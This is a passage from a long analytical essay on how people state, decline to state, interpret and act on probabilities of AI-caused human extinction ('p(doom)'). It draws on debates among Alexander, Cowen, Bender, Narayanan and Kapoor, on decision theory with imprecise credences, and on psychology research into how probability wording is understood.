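Alexander named this suspicion in 2023. His *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* defines the safe uncertainty fallacy as the argument that a situation is completely uncertain, so it will be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it in an essay that The Free Press later reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and that nobody today can foresee the results of AI. He called extinction a "distant possibility", as he did every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

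Alexander tried three ways of making Cowen's argument into a good one. The first is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all humans, so a person should start with a very low probability and keep it until she meets a strong argument. Alexander answers with the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, for which nobody has a record of past cases to start from. For AI, different reference classes give opposite answers. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a probability of about 0%. But Alexander says that a more intelligent human-like species has wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests about 100%. His count is rough, because some of these species lived alongside each other for a long time and others may have evolved into their successors. Still, his point is only that choosing a comparison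 takes an argument, and Cowen hadn't given one.

On the second, extinction is one possibility among a hundred, so it gets 1%. Alexander replies that anybody could lower the risk from the starship this way by thinking of more harmless reasons for the visit, such as that the aliens are missionaries or want to buy uranium. On the third, people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls the early weeks of Covid-19, when, on his account, doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people, announced that there was "no evidence" that it did, and opposed quarantines. He has written about this episode repeatedly, and it helps explain why many of his readers distrust anyone who treats a lack of evidence as reassurance.

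Alexander quoted only part of Cowen's essay. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, but he also supported alignment research and had funded some of it. He also explained why people should go ahead with AI without knowing how it will turn out. He argued that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI would at least bring some benefits. This argument doesn't assume that all will be well, but it works only if AI doesn't add too much danger to whatever was coming anyway. Someone who thinks AI adds a 30% chance of extinction would reject it, so Cowen needs at least a rough idea of a probability that he says nobody can know.

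Tyler Cowen seems to have a forecast, since he wrote that the good effects of AI would considerably outweigh the bad. He also wrote that under radical agnosticism "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", but extinction could come about through many scenarios. If there were 200 mutually exclusive routes to it, each with a 0.1% chance, the total would be 20%. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* wrote that radical uncertainty should instead make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

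Alexander is therefore right that Cowen's agnosticism doesn't support a low estimate. But ignorance doesn't justify a high one either, including the 50% that Alexander again assigns to total uncertainty.

### What people mean when they decline

Some people decline to give a number because they have no credence to report. Economists have long distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It discusses a model related to the "Swiss cheese" models of accident research, in which a disaster happens only if it gets through a hole in every layer of protection. Grossi argues that a person who is indifferent between the possibilities should assign a higher probability to doom than she might first suggest, because of how the layers are related.

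Suppose she gives each of three layers a 50% chance of failing. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³ = 12.5%. If one flaw would defeat all three, it is 50%. Someone who has no idea how the layers are related has no obvious reason to choose either figure.

The safe uncertainty charge doesn't apply to a researcher who refuses to give a number, as long as she doesn't treat her ignorance as a reason to feel safe. But she probably has more of a credence than she thinks. If someone offered her a choice between £100 if humanity was still alive next Tuesday and £100 if a coin landed heads, she would surely choose the first. Her answers to similar questions, with later dates and different odds, would rule out some probabilities and leave her with a range.

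Others decline to give a single number because their belief is a range. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in a note that a forecaster's true belief about AI tends to be a wide range, whereas scoring rules treat it as a single value. A person who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 30%" hasn't hidden anything. She would commit the fallacy only if she then planned as if the answer were 0.1%.

A person may also decline to give a number because nobody has clearly defined the event. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question counts a machine as having reached parity if it does well enough in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. With the outcome defined this way, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but they don't think that passing exams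 shows whether AI can replace workers, let alone whether a government should worry.

P(doom) also doesn't specify what people will do about the danger. A reader of their essay pointed out that astronomers can assume nobody deflects the asteroid. AI has no such natural starting point, because it wouldn't exist without human action, and companies make their products more controllable as part of selling them. The fallacy charge doesn't apply to anyone who asks a safety researcher to state her assumptions, though it would apply to someone who kept objecting to each definition while treating the danger as zero.

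The remaining kinds of refusal all appear in Bender's November 2023 thread about a Reuters report. Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers warned their board of a discovery that could threaten humanity, apparently a system that could do grade-school mathematics. Bender wrote that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "is not a thing", and that the burden of proof lies with people who make extraordinary claims rather than with her. Cowen takes a milder version of this position in the podcast episode introduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), where he says the worriers need to make a more convincing case.

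The safe uncertainty charge barely applies to Bender, because she doesn't argue from uncertainty. She called the idea that text-producing software will lead to AGI and turn on humanity "unscientific nonsense". A safety researcher who takes this as a very low probability, rather than as evasion, understands her correctly. The starship story doesn't work against her either, because it assumes that astronomers have seen the ship, and Bender denies that anyone has seen the equivalent in AI.

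Her argument has a gap of its own. She reasoned that AGI can't do anything because it doesn't exist, but someone could have said the same of the atomic bomb in 1930. Her remark applies to what people face today, while safety researchers are asking what companies might build later. To answer them, she needs her other claims, about what this kind of software can and can't become.

Bender also thinks that answering does harm. She called it an "enormous disservice to the public" to report on extinction as if there were a real debate, and Hanna's refusal to debate the *AI 2027* team fits the same view. An Egyptologist might feel this way if a television producer asked her for the probability that aliens built the pyramids. "One in a million" would be an honest answer, but the producer could then announce that a leading Egyptologist doesn't rule it out. She would be declining because of how her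 answer might be publicised, and anyone who had read her work would know how unlikely she thinks the idea is. The risk is that people who don't know her reasons may conclude that she has none.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't share this worry. According to *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, each of them has debated Kokotajlo, and Kapoor has also debated Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. But they describe what they consider the median outcome and make predictions that others can check to see whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, so the complaint that people who refuse to give a number escape all accountability doesn't apply to them. However, a median outcome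 doesn't show how likely they think the extremes are. Someone whose median outcome is quite ordinary could still give extinction a probability of 5%, or 0.001%.

At the end of her thread, Bender asked journalists to write instead about people who can't challenge an automated decision, workers whom companies exploit, mass surveillance and damage to the environment. Someone could refuse to give a number on these grounds whatever their p(doom). A lawyer could believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still spend her career on people whom a faulty program has denied benefits, because she knows how to help them. She needs a view about the probability only if she also says that the government should spend nothing on preventing extinction.

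### Making a decision with a range

Philosophers and statisticians have worked out in some detail how a person could hold a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, instead of a single number. You can picture it as a committee in the person's head, with each member holding one precise credence from the range. If every member prefers the same option, she should take it. If they disagree, she needs a further rule.

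Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and halves the chance of a £100 billion loss. If the probability of the loss without the measure is *p*, the expected cost in billions of pounds is 100*p* without the measure and 1 + 50*p* with it. The measure pays for itself when 50*p* is greater than 1, so when *p* is above 2%.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with the measure |
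|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 16 |

A person whose credence runs from 5% to 30% doesn't have to narrow it, because the measure is worth its cost at every point in the range. An interviewer who pressed her for a single number would learn nothing that affected this decision. If her range runs from 0.1% to 30%, it doesn't settle the decision, because the measure wastes most of its cost at the bottom of the range and saves 14 at the top.

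A worst-case rule chooses the option with the smaller expected loss at the worst point in the range. In both cases that point is 30%, where the expected loss is 16 with the measure and 30 without it, so under this rule she would act. She could equally adopt a rule of spending money only when every member of the committee agrees, and then she would act in the first case but not in the second. Two people with the same range of 0.1% to 30% can therefore disagree about the measure without disagreeing about AI.

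The break-even point also depends on how well the measure works. If it reduced the chance of the loss by only a tenth, it would be worth taking only if that chance was above 10% to begin with, and even a range of 5% to 30% would no longer be enough to decide whether to take it.

The main Bayesian objection to imprecise credences is that they can lead a person to turn down free money. The philosopher Adam Elga made the argument in 2010 with two bets on the same event. The first bet wins £15 if the event doesn't happen and loses £10 if it does. The second wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains £5 whatever happens.

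If the probability of the event is *p*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* on average and the second 25*p* − 10. The first is worth taking when *p* is below 60% and the second when it is above 40%, so a person with a single credence always takes at least one of them. A woman whose credence runs from 10% to 80% and who follows the worst-case rule would decline both, because the first is worth −£5 at 80% and the second −£7.50 at 10%. She would miss the £5 that taking both bets guarantees. Bayesians see missing a sure gain in this way as closely related to accepting a sure loss, as Anna did in the Dutch book.

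Defenders of imprecise credences reply that she went wrong by looking at the bets one at a time. If she knows that both are coming, she can reason ahead. Once she holds the first bet, adding the second guarantees her £5, so she should add it even under the worst-case rule. If she declines the first, she will decline the second under the same rule and end up with nothing. She should therefore take both. If she doesn't know that a second bet is coming, she can't see that declining the first means giving up a sure gain, so declining it is hardly irrational.

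The reply is good, but imprecise credences have other problems. Evidence can leave a wide range nearly as unhelpful as before. If the woman with the range of 0.1% to 30% sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the loss is coming as if it isn't, Bayes' rule moves her to a range of about 1% to 81%, which still includes the break-even point of 2%. The worst-case rule also makes every decision depend on the top of the range. A critic who wanted to know where a safety researcher got "10%" will want to know the same about her "30%", and she may have no better answer.

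### Who has to justify an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor list many reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI. They set aside reasons for underestimation, partly because they find these less persuasive, but mainly because advocates use high estimates to argue for limits on people's freedom. They conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric" and that these advocates have to justify their numbers and answer concerns about upward bias. If people ever used low estimates to justify restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny of underestimates.

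People can use a burden of proof to decide how to act on poor evidence without deciding what to believe. A juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but her vote doesn't mean she thinks he is innocent. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor can hold that a government shouldn't restrict AI on the present evidence while having no idea whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. Safety researchers who hear their argument as "the risk is low" are mistaking a claim about policy for an estimate of the risk.

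However, Narayanan and Kapoor make this confusion easy. They write that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but don't say there that they may also be vast underestimates. They also claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and promise to defend this in a later essay.

In reply, a reader, Aryeh Englander, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and that no good reference class exists, but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. He added that he wasn't sure the opposite policy was right either. A partial answer is that a person can know an action makes an event more likely without knowing how likely the event is. For example, storing petrol next to a boiler makes a fire more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have to show that restricting AI is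 like that, and by their own account nobody has a theory or a set of past cases that would settle it.

Englander also questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". He asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The advice tests a policy only at the bottom of the range, although it sounds neutral. A rule that makes AI companies report security breaches would probably pass, because it would also prevent ordinary crime. Fire insurance would fail, because it wastes money if the chance of a fire is negligible. Suppose a limit on AI development costs 10 and halves the chance of a loss of 100. It loses 10 if the risk is negligible, but gains 5 on average if the risk is 30%. The test rules out this limit without anyone having to argue that the 30% estimate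 is wrong.

But the worst-case rule doesn't automatically favour restrictions that could themselves be dangerous. Suppose the earlier measure, which costs 1, might either halve the chance of catastrophe or raise it by half. At a probability of 30%, the worst expected loss is 1 + 45 = 46 with the measure and 30 without it, so the rule favours not adopting it. Cowen's fear that a pause would hand China the lead in AI is an argument of this sort. Unlike the claim that "nobody can know", it gives a reason to think that caution could backfire.

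People also disagree about which choice counts as the default. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the freedom to build and use AI as the default, so anyone who wants to limit it must justify doing so. Their opponents at the AI Futures Project reject the idea that governments can label some dangers "speculative" and give them lower priority. Medicines law in most countries puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is acceptably safe. The regulator doesn't have to prove first that the drug is deadly. An ethics scholar who wants companies to prove that hiring software is fair before they sell it is asking for the same arrangement. If she also says that safety researchers must prove the danger of superintelligence before anyone restricts it, she needs to explain why the burden moves from the company to the critic.

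## Experiments on how listeners understand stated probabilities

Ethics scholars worry that the public takes a figure like "10%" as a measurement, while safety researchers expect people to take it as the speaker's opinion. Psychologists have tested both ideas, though mostly with forecasts about rain and football.

### Thirty per cent of what

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues paid 750 people in public places in five cities to explain the forecast "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Participants chose the best and worst of three interpretations: that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that when the weather is as it is today, at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

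About two-thirds of the 103 New Yorkers chose the correct answer, the meteorologists' interpretation. Only a fifth to a third of people did so in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. In all four European cities, the correct answer was the one most often picked as the worst, and one Milanese called a percentage of days "most absurd". People who had lived with probability forecasts for a larger share of their lives chose the correct answer slightly more often (the correlation was 0.2).

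Anyone who chose the region or the time believed rain was certain and only its extent was in doubt. Several people in New York and Berlin, answering in their own words, said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A reader of "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10%" could make the same mistake and conclude that one researcher in ten expects everyone to die, though nobody seems to have checked how many readers do this.

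Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommend saying what a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He then began saying that three to five of every ten people he treated had such a problem, and his patients seemed less anxious.

A safety researcher can't follow this advice, because her probability isn't a share of anything. A young woman in Athens came close to a suitable wording when she said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

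This study gives the ethics scholars some support, since many people evidently look for a group of things to attach a percentage to. But all three multiple-choice answers were groups of things, so the results can't show how many people would have preferred "the forecaster is 30% sure".

### "There is" and "I'd say"

In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) asked 192 online participants to rate eight sentences, each giving an 80% likelihood of rain the next day. The scale ran from 1 (the speaker's subjective opinion) to 4 (objective facts, computation or consensus). The table shows six of the sentences.

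| Beginning of the sentence | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 |
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 |
| There is an 80% chance | 3.01 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 |

The fourth sentence is the first without "I'd say", and its rating is 1.2 points higher, although the event and the number are the same.

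Hubinger's "I personally think" resembles the sentences that people rated as most subjective. "My p(doom) is 10%" also says whose estimate it is. An ethics scholar who takes either sentence as a claim to measurement is probably interpreting it differently than most of these participants would. However, people often drop the first person when they repeat someone else's estimate, as in Aaron Scher's summary of the AI Impacts survey. A sentence like "There is a 10% chance" is shorter, but it doesn't say whose opinion it is. The ethics scholars' worry fits these repeated versions much better than the original statements.

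Rain may be a misleading test case, though. Most people know that meteorologists have instruments and records. But a listener who can't imagine how anybody would calculate the chance of extinction might hear even "there is a 10% chance" as an opinion.

The psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen compared impersonal wording ("there is a probability") with personal wording ("I am certain") in the five studies of *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (2016). When a speaker estimated how long a task would take, participants found the impersonal wording more reliable. In conversations about football, they thought the personal wording showed more personal interest, and they expected its percentage to be about 10% higher than in an impersonal statement. They also thought a lower percentage was enough to recommend a course of action if the speaker used the impersonal wording.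 If this holds for statements about AI, a newspaper that changes "I think" to "there is" makes the same belief sound like a better reason to act.

People who think an event is unlikely can't easily avoid the language of chance, because "I am 10% sure that AI will kill everyone" sounds unnatural. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, asked 154 students whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is a __% chance" sounded more natural for various events, and then had them fill in the blank. The students had chosen "chance" 68% of the time when their number was 50% or lower, and "sure" 62% of the time when it was higher.

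Listeners can take "sure" to reflect a feeling of knowing and "chance" to reflect how often things happen, even when the percentage is the same. In another study, Ülkümen and her colleagues showed 128 students pairs of speakers who gave the same percentage for the same event. For example, Colin was 70% sure he would win a poker tournament, and Shane thought there was a 70% chance that he would. The students had to say which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. In the main analysis, of 105 students, the average student matched 7.78 of 10 such explanations to the speaker the researchers had predicted, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

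This could partly explain why p(doom) sounds like a frequency. Because the researcher's credence is low, she says "chance", and some of her listeners think of counting. But the effect may be small outside the laboratory. The students saw both sentences together and had to choose between them, which made the difference easy to notice. When Fox and Ülkümen asked for ratings instead, "chance" and "probability" moved people towards frequency reasoning by only 0.13 points on a four-point scale.

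A listener can learn little about where a prediction came from by hearing words such as "chance" and "likely". Ülkümen and her colleagues collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from the *New York Times* in 2008 and 2009. Speakers used such words for 94% of the predictions that came from calculation or logic, but also for 51% of those that came from intuition or had no stated source.

### Confidence and trust

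Some ethics scholars fear that giving a percentage makes the speaker seem to know more than she does. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that an adviser is confident, which makes her advice more attractive. Because 10% is a round number, the effect should be weaker for it than for the 5.1% obtained by multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises, which he sensibly reported as about 5%.

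People don't seem to demand certainty from their advisers. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice before predicting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

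This may encourage safety researchers to state probabilities, but it should worry ethics scholars, because it suggests that a speaker who says "about 10%" may win more trust than one who says "nobody knows", even if both have the same evidence.

Admitting how weak the evidence is may reduce trust only slightly. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) told some people that figures in the news, such as unemployment statistics, were uncertain. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* reports only a small loss of trust in the numbers and their sources. Trust fell mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words, and numerical ranges had little effect. However, these were fairly narrow ranges around official statistics, and people may react differently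 to a range of 1% to 30% for the probability of the end of the world.

In *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, Løhre and Teigen (2023) propose that listeners react differently to uncertainty in the speaker and uncertainty in the situation. In a related experiment, reported in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (2020), they asked 259 people to judge leaders who were choosing between, for example, two innovation projects. Participants preferred a leader who said "It is uncertain which option has the greater promise" to one who said "I am uncertain", but they accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone the decision and gather information.

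Safety researchers who use the personal wording make it clearer that 10% is an opinion, but they may look less competent, especially if their company keeps building the technology. The same wording might sound reasonable from someone asking for a pause.

### Experiments with AI risk

Researchers have mostly tested how arguments and themes about AI risk affect people, rather than how percentages do. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme, but they didn't compare warnings with and without a number.

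AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments about AI and then gave their p(doom) again. In the main round, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners often use it.

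A reader of the results offered a likely explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, but the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower her estimate, so campaigners who quote the 5% to alarm people may be reassuring many of them.

The poll is too noisy to prove this. Participants rated a control argument, merely that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. People also gave lower estimates when they answered by pressing buttons marked with ranges, perhaps because two of the buttons were labelled "less than 1%" and "1–5%". Like the college graduates whose estimates fell sharply when they answered in odds, many people apparently had no settled figure to compare with the experts' figure.

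The participants in all these experiments were passers-by, students, online survey respondents and other members of the public. Ethics scholars who audit software may be quicker than these participants to ask what the speaker counted, and safety researchers who bet with their colleagues may be quicker to interpret a stated probability as a credence. To find out, someone would have to show both groups the same estimate, with "I think" in half the copies, and ask how they think the speaker arrived at it.

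### Lina Khan's 15%

Specialists in the same field don't always agree on what its probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a study in Scotland in which 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought that "triggering is likely" meant an avalanche on 8 slopes out of 100. Perhaps some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high, given what is at stake. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that among the general public, "likely" might mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another.

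In 1961 a US military review gave the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general responsible for the phrase, had meant odds of about three to one against. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts that Gray later believed his imprecise language had contributed to the disaster, and argues that a number might have prevented it. Scott Alexander also argues for stating probabilities as numbers.

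But words, unlike numbers, point the listener towards an outcome or away from it. In a lecture on his research, Teigen (2025) describes asking people about two forecasters of the oil price, one who used a positive phrase and one who used a negative phrase. Teigen told some participants that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them judged the forecaster with the positive phrase to be more right, even though the negative phrase implied a higher probability.

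Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun tested this by asking people to complete sentences. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", people give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. When the sentence starts with "It is not quite certain" instead, they give reasons against a rise, such as new oil fields. A speaker who says "There is a 15% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, because" could go on to explain either how a system could escape human control or why she puts an 85% chance on no catastrophe.

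Lina Khan, the former US regulator, indicated how to take her 15% by calling it optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor presented the same number in the opposite way. There is no sign that they disagreed with her about what 15% means, but they seem to have compared it with something different.

A probability of 15% is moderate among the estimates that people in AI exchange. Axios lists Elon Musk at around 20% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. But 15% is far higher than the risks people accept from aircraft or power stations. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun avoided the problem by choosing his own comparison, calling p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This tells listeners which risk he considers lower but leaves them to guess the probability.

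### Separating probability from evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, uses two scales. Its likelihood scale assigns probabilities to phrases: "very unlikely" means 0–10%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "likely" 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how much it agrees. An author can therefore call an event unlikely and state only medium confidence in that finding.

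Under the 2010 guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), authors may state a probability without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high. A reader used to climate reports could therefore assume that a "10%" with no confidence level rests on strong evidence. By the IPCC's criteria, confidence in almost any p(doom) estimate would be low, because there is little direct evidence and experts disagree widely.

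In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people understood the IPCC's probability phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than it was meant to be. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

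American intelligence agencies have a similar standard, Directive 203, but it defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so Khan's 15% would be "very unlikely" in an intelligence report and "unlikely" in a climate report. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tried several ways of explaining the American definitions to 924 people. Some saw the range in brackets after the phrase, some could click to open a table, some could hover over the phrase, and some had no help. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. People's interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time with the brackets, compared with 32% with no help.

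The directive also forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. A hurried reader of "We have low confidence that an attack is very unlikely" may conclude that an attack is fairly likely, when the analyst meant that she thinks it very unlikely but has poor evidence.

"Low confidence" is ambiguous even in a sentence of its own. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), by political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and economist Richard Zeckhauser, divides confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change as new information arrives. In one of their experiments, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people with little forecasting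 experience could tell the three parts apart.

The prospect of new information matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and halves the chance of a £100 billion loss, which two ministers put at 10%. Acting now has an expected cost of £6 billion: £1 billion for the measure and £5 billion for the remaining 5% chance of the loss. The first minister expects no new evidence, so she gains nothing by waiting.

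The second minister expects a study next year that is equally likely to move her estimate to 1% or to 19%. At 1% she would not buy the measure and would face an expected loss of £1 billion. At 19% she would buy it, for an expected cost of £1 billion + £9.5 billion = £10.5 billion. The average is £5.75 billion, so waiting saves her £250 million compared with buying now, provided the disaster can't happen in the meantime. If more than about half a percentage point of the risk falls within that year, she should act now as well. Both ministers' estimates could equally well be described as "10%, low confidence".

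Surveys could ask about Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of confidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 participants at Harvard answered separate questions about their probability and their confidence. But a single answer about confidence doesn't show which of the three parts a respondent had in mind.

### Rewriting "my p(doom) is 10%"

An imaginary safety researcher might set out her estimate like this. The numbers are only an illustration.

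| Part of the statement | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills all, or nearly all, humans |
| Deadline | the end of 2036 |
| Policy assumption | laws and company practices stay roughly as they are |
| Best guess | I think the chance is about 10% |
| Range | I would find 1% or 30% reasonable from a well-informed colleague |
| Basis | my judgement of several arguments, not a count of past cases or a tested model |
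| What would change it | 5% if we could reliably read a system's aims from its inner workings; 20% if a system ran outside its developer's control for a month |

A listener can now see that she and Jacob Hilton, who gave 1–10% for extinction by 2100, are answering different questions. She has also made clear that the number is her own and that she didn't get it by counting. She admits much the same thing about its basis as Hinton did in his remark about wild guesses, but she does so next to the number, where it is harder to overlook.

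The policy line shows that her 10% isn't quite a forecast of what will happen. If she thinks governments may enforce limits that would reduce the risk, her overall estimate is lower than 10%. She could give either figure, as long as she said which it was.

A critic can use the last line to check her reasoning before 2036, which a 10% estimate alone wouldn't allow. If she gives the good news a 40% chance and the bad news a 20% chance, and expects to stay at 10% otherwise, her average future estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%, which matches her current estimate. If she instead gives the good news a 10% chance and the bad news a 50% chance, the average is 14.5%, and that should already be her estimate. Both calculations assume that she won't get both pieces of news.

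The length of her seven-line table is a practical drawback. In focus groups described in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people generally found concise statements easier to understand than complicated ones. A journalist with room for only one line will probably print the 10%. If she wants readers to see at least the outcome, the deadline and the words "I think", she would do better to put them in the same sentence as the number: "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2036, but that's a judgement, not a measurement." The studies of brackets and pronouns suggest that this would work better than an explanation elsewhere, though nobody has tested it on p(doom).

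However she words her forecast, she still has no record of correct extinction forecasts and no reference class that everyone accepts, and the ends of her range come from the same judgement as the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that her statement is perfectly clear and still deny that a government may restrict people's freedom because of it. If a reader thinks she is promoting her employer, the added deadline gives them no reason to change their mind. Bender might well like the table less than the number alone, because the table makes what Bender regards as science fiction look like a subject for careful study.

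## How much of the disagreement is about words

Two people who argue about p(doom) may disagree about AI, or they may agree about AI and use the word "probability" in different senses. It is hard to tell which, partly because philosophers disagree about what a sentence such as "There is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100" asserts. They therefore also disagree about what someone denies by answering, "No, there isn't."

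### "There is a 20% chance." "No, there isn't."

Suppose Dora says the sentence about extinction, and Emil, whose credence is 1%, gives that answer.

Dora may just be reporting her credence. If so, her sentence is true as long as she is honest and knows her own mind, and Emil's answer is odd, because he has no reason to doubt that she believes what she says. If he means that his own credence isn't 20%, they are both right, just as one person can truthfully say "I'm hungry" while another says "I'm not". An ethics scholar who takes Dora to be claiming knowledge about AI has then misunderstood her, because her claim is only about herself.

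This account suits "I'd say there's a 20% chance", which listeners in experiments mostly took as opinion. It fits "There is a 20% chance" less well, for a reason based on an argument by the philosopher Seth Yalcin. "Suppose AI will kill everyone, and my credence that it will is only 20%" is easy to imagine, because people are often wrong about the future. "Suppose AI will kill everyone, and there is only a 20% chance that it will" is much harder to imagine. If the two sentences meant the same thing, they should be equally easy to imagine.

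Dora's sentence could instead be about the evidence, and mean roughly "A sensible person with our evidence would have a credence of 20%." On this reading, Emil contradicts her, provided they have the same evidence in mind. If Dora works at an AI company and has seen test results that Emil hasn't, each could be right about their own evidence. A listener who hears Dora as claiming to know something is also not mistaken, because she could be sincere and still be wrong about what the evidence supports.

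Emil doesn't need a rival figure either. He could answer "No, there isn't" because he thinks the evidence is too thin to support any single number. That answer would be a silly reply to someone who was only describing her state of mind. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view close to Emil's. But Yalcin's comparison is a problem for this account too, since anyone can suppose both that AI will kill everyone and that today's evidence supports only a 20% probability.

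Yalcin, Eric Swanson and Daniel Rothschild have developed versions of another view, expressivism, on which Dora expresses her credence without describing it. A groan expresses pain in this way, while "I am in pain" describes it. Dora proposes 20% for Emil to adopt, much as someone who says "Let's meet at six" proposes a time. Someone who answers "No, let's not" rejects the proposal without calling anything false. Emil and Dora still disagree, because nobody can have a credence of both 20% and 1% in the same claim, but their disagreement doesn't require either of them to have misdescribed a fact. On this view, an ethics scholar who thought Dora was announcing a discovery would be mistaken, but could fairly ask why anyone should adopt Dora's credence.

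The philosopher Sarah Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. Easwaran (2018), in a review also called *Probabilistic Knowledge*, gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant. She can know that it is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left, and this knowledge makes it irrational for her to walk to the right.

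People can know only what is true, and it is unclear how it can be true that the restaurant is probably to the left. The restaurant is either there or it isn't. Yet Easwaran points out that people do call such claims true or false. They say it is true that the Earth will probably warm by at least 1°C in the next century and false that it will probably warm by at least 10°C. Moss resolves the difficulty with a kind of expressivism. Roughly, to call it true that the restaurant is probably to the left is to share that credence.

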